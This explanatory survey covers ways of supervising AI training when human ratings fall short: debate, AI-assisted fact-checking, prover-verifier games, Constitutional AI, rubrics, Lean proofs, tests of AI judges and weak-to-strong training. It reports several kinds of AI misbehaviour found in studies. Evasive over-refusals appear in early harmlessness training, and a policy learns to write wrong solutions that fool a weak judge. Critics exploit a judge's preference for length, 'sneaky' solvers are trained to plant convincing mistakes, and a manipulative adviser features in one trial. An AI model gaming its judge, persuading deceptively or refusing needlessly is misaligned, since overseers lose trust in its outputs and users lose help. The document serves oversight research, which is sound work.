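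Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success when an AI assistant did the research. Raters judged whether individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict with its reasoning. The researchers compared nine versions that showed raters different parts of this work. They focused on 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was low and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

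Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and no other version clearly improved on working alone. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did much better than unaided raters when the assistant was right, but worse when it was wrong. The quotations alone helped when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters apparently used the quotations to form their own view, but tended to adopt the assistant's verdict when they saw it with reasoning or a confidence score.

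The researchers later repeated the trial with the same pool of raters, who had become more practised. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the full analysis with its verdict and confidence score lowered accuracy.

The trial doesn't show how much splitting the sentence into claims contributed, because every version of the assistant did that first. Judging one sentence at a time also misses errors that depend on several sentences. An answer could correctly state that a company's chief executive resigned and that its accounts contained errors, but falsely imply that one led to the other.

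### Debate with human judges

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models by having them debate each other. Only the winner gets the reward, so each side has a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that training would favour honest arguments. Irving and Askell tried out the method with people in place of models.

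Many of the early successes came from experiments in which the judges had the skill to answer the questions but hadn't seen the text the questions were about. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story. Only the debaters could read the story, but the judges could see which quotations from it were genuine. Human judges got 88% of the questions right after a debate, compared with 60% without help. A judge needs no special knowledge to see that a genuine quotation settles a question, so this result is weak evidence about whether debate would help people judge, say, a mathematical proof.

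Hiding the text doesn't guarantee success either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories they hadn't seen in full. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent character chosen because readers of the story had tended to suspect them. Both debaters had instructions to use only facts from the story, so the judge mostly had to choose between two interpretations of the same evidence.

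In most debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick, such as giving a longer argument, adding jargon, reasoning fallaciously or repeating a point it had introduced early on. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. This may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Of the judges who answered the question about bias, only 30% correctly identified the side using a trick, and those who did were less likely to vote for that side.

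Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The average of the two is 52%, barely better than guessing. The order of speaking may not explain the whole gap, because there were only four stories and the order was fixed within each one. The culprit may have been easier to identify in the two stories where the truthful side spoke first.

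Other trials have tested judges who lack expertise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and the gains were similar for people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who were sceptical of it. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among people who accepted the consensus.

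In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. They chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

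The debate group's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished about nine points apart, which could be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each condition.

Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers took a vote among small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Individual judges were also right more often when they were confident. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but they made up only 28% of all judges. Developers could train on those verdicts alone, although Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding uncertain ratings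 made their reward model less accurate.

A single exchange of arguments seems to help less. In Recchia and colleagues' first trial, half the participants saw an argument for each answer before questioning the model. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Jain and colleagues also tried showing raters two opposing analyses of a sentence. This stopped them from relying too much on the assistant, but it didn't make them more accurate.

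### Debate with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges and got very different results. The table shows how often each judge was right before and after reading a debate. The AI judges in the table were not told to start with a particular belief.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
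| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. Most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had more opportunities to mislead them than to teach them something. When the researchers instructed half of the judges to start from a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% but left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged. Developers can't assume that a debate format that works with an AI judge will work with people, or vice versa.

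These trials all measure the judge's accuracy, but RLHF depends on how a model changes when it trains on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with maths problems and a weaker AI judge. One copy of a model wrote a solution and another criticised it. The judge voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The writer's reward was the share of votes that said it was correct, and the critic's reward was the share that said it wasn't.

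Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as training continued. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7% and kept accuracy near it for much longer. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap.

The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for longer critiques. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of up to 150 words, but this also cut short some explanations that might have helped. Human raters also tend to favour longer answers, so a critic trained on their judgments might need a similar limit.

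### Training models to write checkable solutions

A model trained only to get the right answer can become harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem several times, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. According to OpenAI, where the team worked, people made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

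To keep the solutions legible, the researchers trained a large model, the solver, against a much smaller one, the checker. In each round, the checker first learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as a reward model. The solver then trains in two roles, a helpful one that is rewarded for correct solutions the checker scores highly and a sneaky one that is rewarded for wrong solutions the checker scores highly. The researchers add the new solutions to the checker's training data for the next round, so it learns to give lower scores to the kinds of wrong solutions that have just fooled it.

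The table shows the solver's reward when its solution scores above its batch's average, where V is the amount above average. Every other solution gets −1, so in either role the solver needs an above-average score from the checker.

| Role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +V | −V |
| Sneaky | −V | +V |

The checker is trained to accept the helpful solver's correct solutions and reject all wrong ones, including those written to fool it. Over several rounds, the sneaky solver needed more and more training to find a convincing mistake. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solver's work, although no people took part in the training. By the end, the helpful solver's solutions were about as easy to check as the untrained model's and were correct far more often.

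The sneaky solver's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, though the researchers say this part of the human trial had design flaws. If the result holds, some of the same mistakes get past both small checkers and people in a hurry, which would explain why training against a small checker helps people too.

Making the solver's work legible lowered its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% for the legible solver, compared with 80% for a solver trained only on correctness. They avoided nearly all of this loss by using two models. They trained one only to find the right answer, and the other to rewrite its solution in a form that a small checker can verify, while keeping the same final answer. In their experiments with smaller models, accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after. A version of the older method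 reached only 22.3%.

Kim and Lee didn't test the rewritten solutions on people. The second model also rewrites the first model's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total in this case, and a clear explanation of a wrong answer might mislead a rater more than a muddled one. Both methods rely on training problems with known answers. They would be most useful if models that learned to write clearly on such problems also wrote clearly on problems without an answer key, a question Kirchner and colleagues left for later work.

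### How capable the helpers need to be

A weak model's arguments and critiques are not much use, so these aids have a version of the problem that held back early RLHF. In the interview *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, recalls that he and his colleagues tried to use debate for safety before the company existed, but "the models weren't good enough" and they had basically no results. He says the same technique now works but gives no details.

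Published experiments fit this account. Kenton and colleagues note that in a 2023 study, debates helped judges when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were instances of GPT-4. They also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, in which debate between models without special training helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A helper can sometimes be useful even if it is weaker than the model it checks. In the trial by Wachowiak and colleagues, the model that sent warnings was weaker than the manipulative adviser. In simulations with AI models in place of people, even much weaker helpers cut the rate of successful manipulation by about 21 percentage points. Noticing that an adviser is pushing one option may take less skill than working out which option is best.

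In legibility training, the checker has to be weaker than the solver, but not too weak. Kirchner and colleagues got good results with checkers pretrained with between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solver's computing power. When the checker had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced poor solvers. When the checker was as large as the solver, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read, and the checker didn't become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a sneaky solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker so similar to it, but they couldn't rule out that unsuitable training settings were the cause.

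As models become more capable, raters also lose some of the signs of error they rely on. Many of the people who caught the model's mistakes in Recchia's first trial did so because it contradicted itself, which a stronger model would do less often. Debate may help, because the critic can be a copy of the model under review and so improves with it, but the judge doesn't improve in the same way. When Kenton and colleagues made their AI judge even weaker, the solver learned to exploit it sooner. Adding another round, in which the solver replied to the critique, made up for the weaker judge, but each extra round would add to a human judge's reading time.

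## AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks in place of human ratings

Developers often spare human judges this reading by not having people rate individual outputs. People still make judgements, but earlier, when they write the principles for an AI judge, list the criteria for a good answer, or choose the test an answer has to pass.

### Comparing answers under written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a model's in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would readily help someone break into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it, repeating the last two steps several times. The researchers then fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers.

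The new model wrote two answers to each of about 183,000 harmful prompts. An AI judge compared each pair using one of 16 principles, drawn at random. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ..." The researchers used the judge's probability for each answer as the label, which worked much better than rounding it to 0 or 1. A label of 70% trains the reward model just as many human ratings that split 70–30 would.

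Nobody had to read those pairs, but people still supplied 135,000 comparisons of helpfulness and made another 18,000 to judge the finished models. They found the new models more harmless than models trained on human ratings of harm, probably in part because the instructions to raters had changed. Earlier raters had picked the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", while the people judging the finished models were told to prefer answers that explained the objection.

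Such a mistake is quicker to fix in a written principle than in human ratings, which may have to be collected again. After too much training, the new models could be overly harsh, or add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

The judge still has to interpret the principles correctly. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tested this on 438 comparisons where people had already chosen the better answer. Larger models did better, especially when they reasoned in writing first, and came close to a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", which leaves nearly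 all of the judgement to the model. They concluded that general and specific principles are both useful.

### Criteria that experts write once

A rubric, like the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, gives the judge narrower questions. Suppose someone writes that their father had crushing chest pain for 20 minutes that has now stopped. A doctor might write criteria that give an answer 10 points for saying to call an ambulance and 4 for listing symptoms to watch for, and take off 8 for advising them to wait until morning. An AI judge then decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

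The doctor has to think about the question only once, however many answers the policy writes. But an answer that meets both positive criteria and recommends a dangerous dose of a drug gets full marks, because the doctor didn't anticipate that mistake. Training on the rubric doesn't teach the policy to avoid it, so someone has to keep reading the answers and adding criteria.

### Tests, known answers and proofs

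When a task has a definite answer, the reward can be 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely this way in early 2025, rewarding mathematical answers that matched the known result and programs that passed tests. It still used reward models trained on preferences to make R1 helpful and harmless in general conversation.

A good check catches every error of the kind it covers, however convincing the answer is, but no others. Wen's programs, which had to pass only two easy tests, show how much a weak check can miss. A check also gives no guidance when every attempt fails, whereas a rater could still pick the less wrong of two failures. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts.

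In mathematics, automatic checks can go far beyond what raters could manage. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A specialist who needed two days to check each paper would take about six working years to check them all.

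About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, explains that a person still has to decide whether that statement matches the one in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a Lean version that looks right but accidentally allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof. For example, any claim about all even prime numbers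 greater than 2 can be proved, because there are no such numbers.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only one corollary.

Even reading the statement can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

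A checked proof may also leave mathematicians without the understanding they wanted. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until a person has studied the proof. Lean also doesn't check whether a result matters or whether the paper explains it well, so people have to judge both.

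### How researchers test a judge against people

Principles and rubrics both depend on an AI judge, so developers need to know whether its verdicts can stand in for people's. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that compares the judge with each rater in turn:

1. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 outputs, and the AI judge rates them too.
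2. The researchers set one person aside, say Ann. For each output, they calculate the share of the other raters who agree with Ann and the share who agree with the judge.
3. They count how often the judge does at least as well as Ann, and how often Ann does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. They test whether the judge's result is significantly higher than Ann's minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts.
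5. They repeat this for every rater and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose three experts compare 100 pairs of answers, and we check how well the judge and one of the experts, Ann, each agree with the other two. They tie on 70 pairs, the judge does better on 12, and Ann does better on 18. The judge therefore does at least as well as Ann on 82% of pairs, and Ann does at least as well as the judge on 88%. To pass, the judge's score must be clearly above 68%, which is 20 points below Ann's, and it is (p ≈ 0.006). If Ann were a crowd worker, the score would have to be clearly above 78%, and the judge would fail because a 4-point margin could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.23). A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the test allows the largest gap when those people are experts.

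Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them, though on one of the nine only after the researchers put four example ratings in the prompt. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, in which experts compare conversations with chatbots, the task closest to RLHF. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority there 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time. Each expert had rated only about 82 pairs, usually with just one other expert to compare against, so the models may have failed because there was too little data rather than because they were bad judges.

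A model can also pass overall but fail on specific qualities. GPT-4o passed on a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, but every model failed on four of the ten qualities that the experts had rated. Most of those four required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

The test needs people who each rate many outputs. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate only ten pairs each, too few pairs to compare the judge with any individual rater, so it used an average across all of them. That average estimates how often the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen person, but it doesn't show whether the judge passes the test.

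### Judges that are consistent and wrong

A judge that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong, because repeating the question reveals only its random errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92%. Yet their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, and Llama's were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Both judges are old, and the answers came from a very small version of GPT-2, so stronger judges may do much better.

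Asking a different model is a better test, but models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several judges the same 5,003 questions about whether, or how well, an output met a criterion. Three were recent low-cost language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and another was Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the mistakes.

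On yes-or-no criteria for health answers, the language models matched the human majority 70% to 80% of the time. On graded criteria for essays by language learners, they gave the same grade as the human raters only 14% to 30% of the time, while individual raters matched the others' average 51% of the time. On all seven datasets with graded criteria, the models agreed with one another more than with people.

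Some of this disagreement may not be error. The judges usually graded more harshly than people did, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. On four of the six datasets that allow the comparison, the judges also agreed with the human consensus slightly more closely than an individual rater did. Such judges could do well in Calderon's test and still share mistakes that a vote among them wouldn't remove.

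### When people can't supply the right answers

All of these tests treat people's ratings as the standard. Calderon and colleagues proved that for choices between fixed options, a judge that always gives the majority verdict gets a perfect score on their measure. If most raters wrongly say that Los Angeles is further west than Reno, the highest-scoring judge will give the same wrong answer.

Suppose the human majority is right on 60 of 100 hard pairs of outputs. An AI judge that is right on all 100 agrees with people 60% of the time. Another judge that is right on the same 60 pairs as people, but repeats 30 of their 40 mistakes, agrees with them 90% of the time and is right on only 70 pairs. A developer who chose the judge by its agreement with people would pick the worse one. Developers most need an AI judge for work that people can't rate reliably, but they can't use people's ratings of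 that work to tell whether the judge is good.

Statistical corrections have the same problem. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small set of human labels to measure how often a judge flags bad answers (t) and how often it wrongly flags good ones (f). If a share R of all answers is bad, then:

share flagged = tR + f(1 − R)

If a judge flags 80% of bad answers (t) and 10% of good ones (f), and 24% of all answers get a flag, the failure rate R must be 20%. The method also allows for uncertainty in t and f, which can be large when there are few human labels. But it assumes the human labels are correct. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and people and the judge both miss the same half of these errors but make no other mistakes. The judge will then match every human label, and the method will estimate a failure rate of 10%.

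Developers can partly avoid this by testing judges on questions with known answers or on correct work with planted errors. They then have to assume that a judge that does well on those tests will also do well on real work that nobody can check.

### Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Another possibility is that a strong model can learn the right lesson from flawed ratings. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a weak model in place of the human raters. They trained the weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result as:

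gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the strong model's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. GPT-4 recovered roughly half of the gap on standard language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It had probably already learned the relevant ideas from its general training, so it could identify the task even from flawed labels. When the researchers also trained it to favor its own confident predictions over the labels, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

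The result was much worse for reward models, the case that matters most for RLHF, where the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also warned that a strong model might imitate people's mistakes more easily than a small model's, because its training data is full of human writing.

In 2024, Moses Charikar and colleagues helped to explain when the method works. For a simplified case, in which the student predicts numbers and could in principle learn the correct ones, they proved that:

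student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

The student is guaranteed to improve by at least as much as it fails to copy its supervisor. Random mistakes are hard to copy because they follow no pattern, but the student can easily pick up a systematic preference for confident answers, and may then end up no better than the raters.

Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Developers might therefore do better to collect accurate ratings of work that people can judge than unreliable ratings of harder work.

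### Checkable work, open-ended work and the raters who remain

AI has recently improved more on tasks where developers can easily check its work than on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between its performance on the two. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

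METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar difference in November 2026. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that they are not yet reliable judges of that kind of work.

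The report points out that reinforcement learning has driven progress in maths and coding, where a program can check the result, and is harder to apply elsewhere. This is a plausible reason why AI is weaker at open-ended tasks, but those tasks may also be harder for other reasons, such as vague goals. AI doesn't do badly at every open-ended task, though. In King and Worthington's study, former journal editors usually preferred AI peer reviews to human ones.

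The experts who rejected the agents' papers could still tell that the work wasn't good enough, so their ratings could help train better models. But the training would be limited by how fast experts can read papers.

The leading companies now combine human and AI ratings. In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses the company's published constitution, a much longer successor to the 16 principles, to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. People still review responses for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and real users' requests often have no answer key or test to check a response against.
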